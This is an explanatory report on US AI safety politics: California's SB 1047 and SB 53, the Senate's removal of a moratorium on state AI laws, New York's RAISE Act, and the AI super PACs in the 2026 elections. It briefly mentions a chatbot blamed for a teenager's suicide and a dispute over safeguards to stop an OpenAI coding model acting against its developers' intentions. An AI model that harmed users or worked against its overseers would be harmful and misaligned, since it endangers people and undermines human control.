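The bill's supporters were more varied. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Elon Musk supported it even though he owned an AI company. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, and more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

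On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names, including 37 current employees of companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta).

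These 37 people could contradict their employers' claims about how burdensome the tests would be, and some of them knew the work firsthand. They also took a greater risk than the former employees, whose companies could no longer fire them. But they were a very small share of the staff, and Newsom could reasonably wonder what the rest thought. The statement also came too late to affect the bill's wording, because he could only sign or veto it.

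### Polls, calls and why they were weak

Polls on SB 1047 matched the positions of the groups behind them. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024 and found 59%, 65% and then 70% support for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The difference is mostly due to the questions. The institute described a law that would make developers of advanced AI conduct safety tests and hold them liable if they failed to take precautions and a catastrophe followed, but it did not mention any cost. The chamber described a new agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. It said small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The chamber's wording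 was more misleading, because most of the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and few small startups spend that much. But neither question shows what people thought about the bill before a pollster described it, and many had probably never heard of it.

Supporters also publicised a national YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters backed the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The Economic Security Project, which is affiliated with one of the bill's co-sponsors, paid for the poll. The result doesn't show that anyone would vote against Newsom for rejecting the bill, and term limits prevented him from running for governor again. But a governor with presidential ambitions has some reason to care what voters in other states think.

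Transformer also cites a finding that voters would hold Newsom personally responsible if an AI catastrophe followed a veto. This would worry him only if he thought a catastrophe was likely and that people would remember his decision. The more immediate risk was that technology donors would be angry if he signed the bill.

Over 4,000 supporters of the bill called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by the bill's supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum. California has about 39 million people, so that is roughly one call for every 10,000 residents. Legislators in the New Hampshire experiment received about one email for every 1,000, on a bill that had attracted much less lobbying. Newsom also knew that an organised campaign had encouraged the calls. He may have learned from them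 that some people cared strongly, but not that ignoring those people would hurt him much politically.

### The veto

In mid-September, Newsom said that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". He told the Los Angeles Times (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*) that it was one of those rare bills where the decision depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was. If he did decide that way, personal access to him mattered far more than polls, but he may have been making light of a difficult choice.

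Newsom's veto message gave two main reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. It also applied strict rules to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or with sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted."

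Newsom could plausibly have vetoed the bill on its merits. Regulating how people use a technology, instead of the technology itself, is a common approach, and some AI researchers preferred it. In May, well before the final lobbying campaign, he had publicly warned legislators against overregulating AI. That year he also signed 17 other AI bills and a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which technology trade groups opposed. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted in KQED's *California Blinks*, suggested that people in Sacramento who couldn't predict the bill's effects may simply have thought a veto was safer.

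Others think Newsom gave in to the industry. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. The Democratic donor Ron Conway, who had stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other policies. Opponents had ways to reach Newsom that most of the 4,000 callers lacked, but none of this proves that he traded his veto for anything.

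Newsom's own explanation is the best evidence against the view that he vetoed the bill on its merits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued on thezvi that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed, and that Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom wanted the bill to cover smaller models, he could have asked for that.

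Newsom's first stated reason for the 2024 veto, that the bill focused on the largest models, is hard to believe. In 2025 he signed a bill with the same focus, and most of its duties fell on even fewer companies. He may have changed his mind, but it's more likely that his real objection in 2024 was to the burden on developers. It's still unclear whether he came to this view by himself or because the industry pressed him.

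### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work on new safeguards with experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The Los Angeles Times wrote that he might have been anticipating criticism. At that point the group could easily have been symbolic, since setting up a panel does not commit a governor to any action.

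The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The report did not endorse any bill. Under the slogan "trust but verify", it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess their models, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

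Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and for several months it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing project. In July, weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. This let his office promote the bill, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, as one that "enacts recommendations" of Newsom's own experts. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto the bill as unscientific, and he could point to the report if companies complained. Evidently, an expert panel appointed by the decision-maker can provide political cover that a poll commissioned by campaigners cannot.

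| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
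| Liability | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing risk |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

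In SB 53, Wiener kept the requirement to publish safety frameworks but gave up most of the consequences for causing harm. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement before the final vote. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have brought a $100 million penalty. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

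SB 53 is stricter in one respect. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047's main penalties required harm or imminent danger.

The new law closely resembles half of what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. It requires companies to be honest and to publish their frameworks before any harm occurs, lets them decide most of what the frameworks contain, and gives them 15 days to report incidents. It omits the other half, that developers should share liability after a catastrophe, so Wiener got less on liability than Anthropic had been willing to accept the year before.

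Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. But the opposition was much quieter than in 2024. The simplest explanation for Newsom's signature is that SB 53 would cost companies less and followed his own experts' advice. Public demand may have mattered earlier, by making it embarrassing for him to veto SB 1047 and offer nothing in its place. If so, the campaign for the failed bill deserves some credit for the law, though Newsom, who had already signed 17 AI bills, might have convened experts anyway.

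### OpenAI's subpoenas

Some groups that supported regulation faced legal demands from OpenAI. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from the company to Nathan Calvin's home. Calvin had by then moved to Encode, which had co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills. In October he made the subpoena public and said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies' promises.

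OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics, and pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. That was a legitimate reason to ask Encode about its links to Musk, but it is less clear why the case required Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation, and even if OpenAI didn't intend it that way, a small nonprofit would hesitate to lobby if it expected to need lawyers.

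Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas the day Calvin's account of them appeared. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", acknowledged that saying so might risk his career, and warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Calvin's post had already made the subpoenas public, so Achiam could discuss them without revealing anything confidential.

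OpenAI did not dismiss Achiam. In February 2026, four months after his objection, it disbanded his team and gave him the title of chief futurist, calling the change a routine reorganisation. That gap is too long to infer that the change was punishment, and companies reorganise for many reasons. His objection didn't visibly change OpenAI's approach to the subpoenas.

### Enforcing SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation. It said those safeguards were necessary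 only when a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about a voluntary promise. Now OpenAI could be fined up to $1 million per violation if the Midas Project was right, though only the attorney general can bring a case. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. If a safety researcher gets a precise commitment into the framework, the state can enforce it, so the company's lawyers will want the wording to be vague.

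## The Senate's 2025 vote against barring state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans wrote a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. If Congress had adopted it, Newsom might never have had SB 53 to sign. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after weeks of protest from state officials, bereaved parents and the audience of a right-wing podcast. The margin makes the public's victory look more decisive than it was, because the clause had seemed likely to pass a day earlier.

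### How the clause got through the House

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing on 8 May 2025. Days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added it to President Trump's bill of tax breaks and spending cuts. Supporters argued that developers couldn't comply with 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Congress had often replaced state laws with a national standard, but had almost never overridden them without setting one.

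On 16 May, 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to drop the clause. They included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. The House passed the bill anyway on 22 May, by a single vote. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described support for the AI clause at that point as narrow but mostly uncontentious. The clause took up a few lines of a 940-page bill and is a good example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

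On 3 June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause. Two days later, she told a hearing that she had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported. She also promised to vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the clause intact, a serious threat given how narrowly it had passed. Other Republicans had similar concerns, according to NOTUS, but that does not show that they had also missed the clause.

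### The broadband condition

Republicans put the clause in a budget bill because the Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. But the Senate's Byrd rule requires everything in a budget bill passed this way to affect the budget, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws doesn't obviously do that.

Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal funding, so that states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new grants for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, approved this on 21 June, surprising lobbyists on both sides. She reopened the question five days later, and Cruz's staff clarified that a state would risk its share of an older $42.5 billion broadband fund only if it accepted some of the new money.

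The broadband condition got the clause past the Byrd rule, but Axios (2025) concluded that it "backfired". It gave opponents a better argument, because people with no opinion about AI could now worry about rural internet access. The threat was greatest for rural Republican states. By Obsolete's figures, Montana's share of the older fund equals 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

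### Who objected

Opposition grew through June. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter from 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also wrote to Congress. More than 140 civil society groups joined a campaign organised by the technology policy group Demand Progress.

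Parents whose children had died after online harm asked senators to remove the clause. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing a chatbot company that she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that she wrote the ban would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". Nashville's musicians objected because the clause threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, publicised a poll showing opposition in both parties and said that more than 60,000 people had urged the Senate to let states enforce their laws.

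Technology companies disagreed about the clause. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and a lobbying group funded by Meta spent at least $1 million on advertising to support it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the clause "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article. Senators who opposed it could cite the head of a frontier developer when colleagues accused them of holding back American AI.

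### From 29 June to 1 July

By late June, The Texas Tribune (2025) counted four Republican senators among the clause's most ardent opponents: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which passed the ELVIS Act. With all 47 Democrats, they would have had 51 votes, just enough to remove the clause.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. She accepted partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Without her, the opponents had at most 50 reliable votes, and an amendment fails on a tie.

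That night, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not work because they covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar objection in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She warned that social media companies would call any attempt to restrain them an undue burden.

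On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent the legal analysis to Senate leaders, and a coalition of over 130 organisations attacked the new text. At about 8 a.m., the conservative lawyer Mike Davis rang Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and asked for the first hour of his podcast, *War Room*. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes what followed. Davis and Bannon urged listeners to contact their senators, and Davis later said that 3,000 people had done so a total of 9,000 times. Bannon also rang Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced that she had abandoned it. She confirmed this two hours later, saying the text could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole clause, and Susan Collins,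 a moderate Republican from Maine, soon joined them.

Republicans still hoping to save the clause waited for Trump to support it publicly. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists heard that he would endorse it at 1 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Davis had been urging the president's staff to keep him quiet. Trump made no statement, and soon after 4 a.m. the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. It then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

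### Why 99 to 1 is misleading

Cruz, who had written the Senate version of the clause, voted to remove it. Axios (2025) reported that he had suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded individual votes, but that Blackburn asked for a roll call. Once the clause was certain to lose, supporting it would only have given a senator's future opponents material for attack ads. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced his retirement.

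Senators' statements while the outcome was uncertain give a better estimate of the opposition. The 47 Democrats, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins make 52 opponents. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns, which might bring the total to 54. Some of the remaining Republicans may have had private doubts, but most had been prepared to pass the compromise the day before. Cruz claimed it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had reason to exaggerate, but lobbyists counting votes on Monday morning also thought it would pass.

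Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, presents the margin as rare unanimity about the dangers of a ban. It is better evidence that about 45 senators who could have accepted the clause didn't want voters to see them defending it. This concern for their reputations affected their votes only after the result was settled.

### Did public anger decide it?

The outcome of the vote depended on Blackburn. The text of the compromise did not change in the 24 hours between her accepting and rejecting it, so something she heard in that time must have changed her mind. The two main possibilities are the legal analysis, which showed her that the deal would not protect Tennessee's laws, and Bannon's audience, which showed her that many conservatives would support her if she abandoned it.

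Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. It had reason to, since a senator would not want to appear to take orders from a podcaster, but Bannon also had reason to claim the credit. Blackburn had criticised the clause since May because of the ELVIS Act, and she said she withdrew because the text failed the people she wanted to protect. The analysis therefore probably gave her the reason to withdraw, and the calls made it easier to act on. She was breaking a deal with her committee chair on a bill the president badly wanted, so an assurance from Trump's most committed supporters was useful political cover.

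The 9,000 contacts were few by the standards of national politics, an average of 90 per senator, with many from the same people. However, the experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan suggest that the number of contacts matters less when legislators learn something from them. Republican senators already knew that Democrats and consumer groups disliked the clause, but they may not have known that *War Room* listeners did too.

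Republicans could argue against the moratorium on states' rights grounds, which had nothing to do with AI's dangers. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and would probably have objected to a similar ban on almost any subject. But the Associated Press found that many conservatives also distrusted technology companies, partly because they believed social media platforms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic. Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, called that hostility "the differentiating factor".

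The clause could never have got 60 votes as an ordinary bill, so its only chance was the budget process. But that process allows unlimited amendments, so Republican leaders couldn't stop Blackburn from forcing a vote. They had promised Trump the bill by 4 July and had no time for a long fight over one clause.

The vote was less encouraging than it looked for people who want rules on the most advanced models. Transformer points out that Blackburn accepted the compromise while she believed it protected children and musicians, even though that version would still have discouraged states from passing laws like SB 53 for five years. Transformer suggests that a moratorium blocking only state rules about extreme risks would probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but later federal proposals moved in that direction.

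### Preemption after the vote

Less than five months later, House Republicans were considering adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 18 November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on social media. Opponents reacted more quickly this time, and 36 attorneys general objected a week later, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that more than 270 state lawmakers had also objected. The measure did not become law.

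Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had proposed. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an order can make states hesitate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

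In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. In a letter, it called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Four months later, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House evidently hadn't ruined his standing with Republicans, though the result doesn't show that voters chose him for his AI bill.

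Trump's populist supporters could not always restrain him either. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 others asked him to have powerful models tested before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that he pulled out of signing an executive order on AI that week, after technology billionaires lobbied him.

Congress took up state AI laws again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). The draft would override state rules for three years but, unlike the 2025 clause, would offer federal rules in exchange, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, and its allies collected thousands of petitions from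 Massachusetts voters.

The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would leave state laws protecting minors in place. This is close to the bargain that Transformer's author thought could have passed in 2025, because it spares the laws with the most public support and blocks the kind that Wiener wrote.

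On 19 November 2026, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but states could keep any that were more protective. The petitions may have influenced her, but she made the change two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, when she needed Republican votes in the House much less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the proposal and that she may go ahead without him. A floor would leave unsolved much of the problem that the technology industry wanted Congress to address. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan had not released the full text.

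At the beginning of December, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which Fiefia was still arguing against a three-year override of state AI laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary bill, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

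## New York's RAISE Act, its sponsor's defeat and the 2026 midterms

In June 2025, while Congress was deciding whether to stop states from regulating AI, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member from Manhattan who had trained as a computer scientist. When he ran for Congress a year later, a political network funded by AI investors and executives spent over $8 million against him, and he lost. Legislators elsewhere considering similar bills have good reason to ask whether the bill caused his defeat.

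### What the RAISE Act required

As passed, the act applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. These companies had to publish a safety protocol and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban on dangerous releases made the act closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

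Supporters publicised a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. As in California, most respondents had probably never heard of it before the pollster described it. Broad public support for safety rules in general also gave Governor Kathy Hochul little reason to prefer a strict version of the bill to a mild one.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. These duties take effect on 1 January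 2027.

California's SB 53 probably made it easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. President Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws only days earlier, and she could answer that California already required large developers to do most of what the act required. But SB 53 also allowed companies to ask New York to adopt its milder text instead, and the final act used most of it.

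### The two donor networks

Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, launched in August 2025. Its main donors are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had fought SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it backs candidates of either party who favour a single national approach to regulation. It borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose 2024 advertisements were about issues voters cared about and didn't mention cryptocurrency.

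Its first advertisements followed this plan. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described one supporting a Texas candidate. The advertisement called him a stalwart "Trump conservative", and its only reference to technology was "American technology investment". If it had won him the election, the result would not have shown that Texans wanted less regulation of AI.

According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network has a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission) and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Estimates of the network's funds differ partly because of this structure. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission.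 The larger figure covers the whole network and may include unpaid pledges.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that its nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that none of its money could go to elections, as Sledge notes, though Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because spending Anthropic's money on policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

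### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores ran in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan, so the June 2026 primary would effectively decide who went to Congress. He proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models and plans for an emergency shutdown if AI development turned catastrophic. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and equity in AI companies to pay people who had lost their jobs to AI.

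Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then. The network's advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the government, and the donations he received from Palantir employees. The network apparently hoped to make an example of him, as Fairshake had done in 2024 by spending over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency.

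Pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The Public First network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent over $13 million. A group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen spent $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million.

Reports of the total range from $21 million to $27 million, mostly because they include different groups.

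| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Over $8.1 million | Think Big's spending against Bores |
| Over $13 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for him |
| $21.3 million | Both of the above, from FEC records |
| Over $19 million | All the pro-safety super PACs' spending for him |
| About $27 million | All AI-related super PACs, for and against |

Sledge calculated the $21.3 million from FEC records. Subtracting Think Big's $8.1 million leaves about $13.2 million, which matches Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Reports published after the November election, including NDTV Profit's, say Public First spent $15 million on the race. They do not explain the extra $2 million, which might be money Public First passed to other groups or spending that FEC records put in another category.

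Bores came second with about 35% of the vote to 39% for Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. At least six other candidates ran. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* put John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg third, with 10.8%.

### Did the bill cost him the seat?

Bores was an underdog before Leading the Future spent anything. Lasher had been Hochul's policy director, and both Hochul and Nadler endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, spent at least $10 million supporting him. Together with Think Big's $8.1 million, that put at least $18 million on Lasher's side, close to the $19 million that AI groups spent for Bores. Outside money was roughly balanced, and the largest known contribution against Bores came from Bloomberg, who had other reasons to back Lasher.

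On Kalshi, a market where people bet on elections, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Some observers think the attacks helped him by making him nationally famous. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so some of Bores's gain may have come from the collapse of weaker candidates. Bores also gained in the polls. He trailed by nine points in April, polls in May had him within four points or slightly ahead, and he lost by about four. Both sides spent heavily, so it is hard to say how much either achieved.

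The winner, Lasher, was not a clear opponent of AI regulation either. He promised to support a national moratorium on data center construction and to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance. Leading the Future had defeated the RAISE Act's author and helped elect Lasher, but in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Bores's bill drew both Leading the Future's attack and most of the money spent to counter it. Without the bill, Leading the Future and Public First would both have ignored him, and he would have had much less national press coverage. The next legislator to write such a bill might get less support. Safety donors can afford to spend $19 million on one famous race, but not on every state legislator who sponsors a testing bill, and Leading the Future could attack several little-known candidates for what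 it spent against Bores.

Three other sponsors of state AI bills won their races. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a US House seat in California in November. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law who made his record on AI central to his campaign, won one in that state's 8th district. Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose bill the White House had opposed, won his state senate primary in June. Bores, the only one of the four to lose, faced a rival backed by the local party establishment. Four races are too few to estimate the electoral risk of sponsoring AI regulation, especially since Public First helped Wiener and Rutinel. It gave $3 million to a pro-Wiener committee, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

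The attack on Bores could still have deterred legislators who weren't in the race. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, who believes that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety at all. If a legislator quietly dropped a bill after watching the advertisements against Bores, the election result would not reflect it. Researchers could check for this by comparing the number and strictness of state AI bills before and after the race, though the threat of federal preemption would also discourage legislators.

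The attack had consequences for the donors too. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, but after the primary he abandoned plans to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit attributes this to "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. It is a rare case of staff apparently changing how an executive spends his own money, and it cost the network the planned donation without changing OpenAI's own policies. Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who had lobbied against SB 1047, said in October that he would not give again.

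### What the networks won in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. According to early counts reported by NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First had won (59%), compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future (85%), which still had two races uncalled. But Leading the Future supported many candidates who were nearly certain to win anyway. A network that backed 40 sure winners and eight sure losers would have a success rate of 83% without changing any result.

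Close races are more informative, and Leading the Future did badly in them. Its largest general-election spending was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though NDTV Profit puts the figure at over $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked vulnerable, so it may not have contributed to her defeat.

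Republicans whom American Mission backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Stan cites a Fortune analysis, which found that most Republicans supported by either side in the closest races lost. If the networks' positions on AI had decided these races, the Republicans backed by Public First, which favors regulation, should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future, but it seems they did not.

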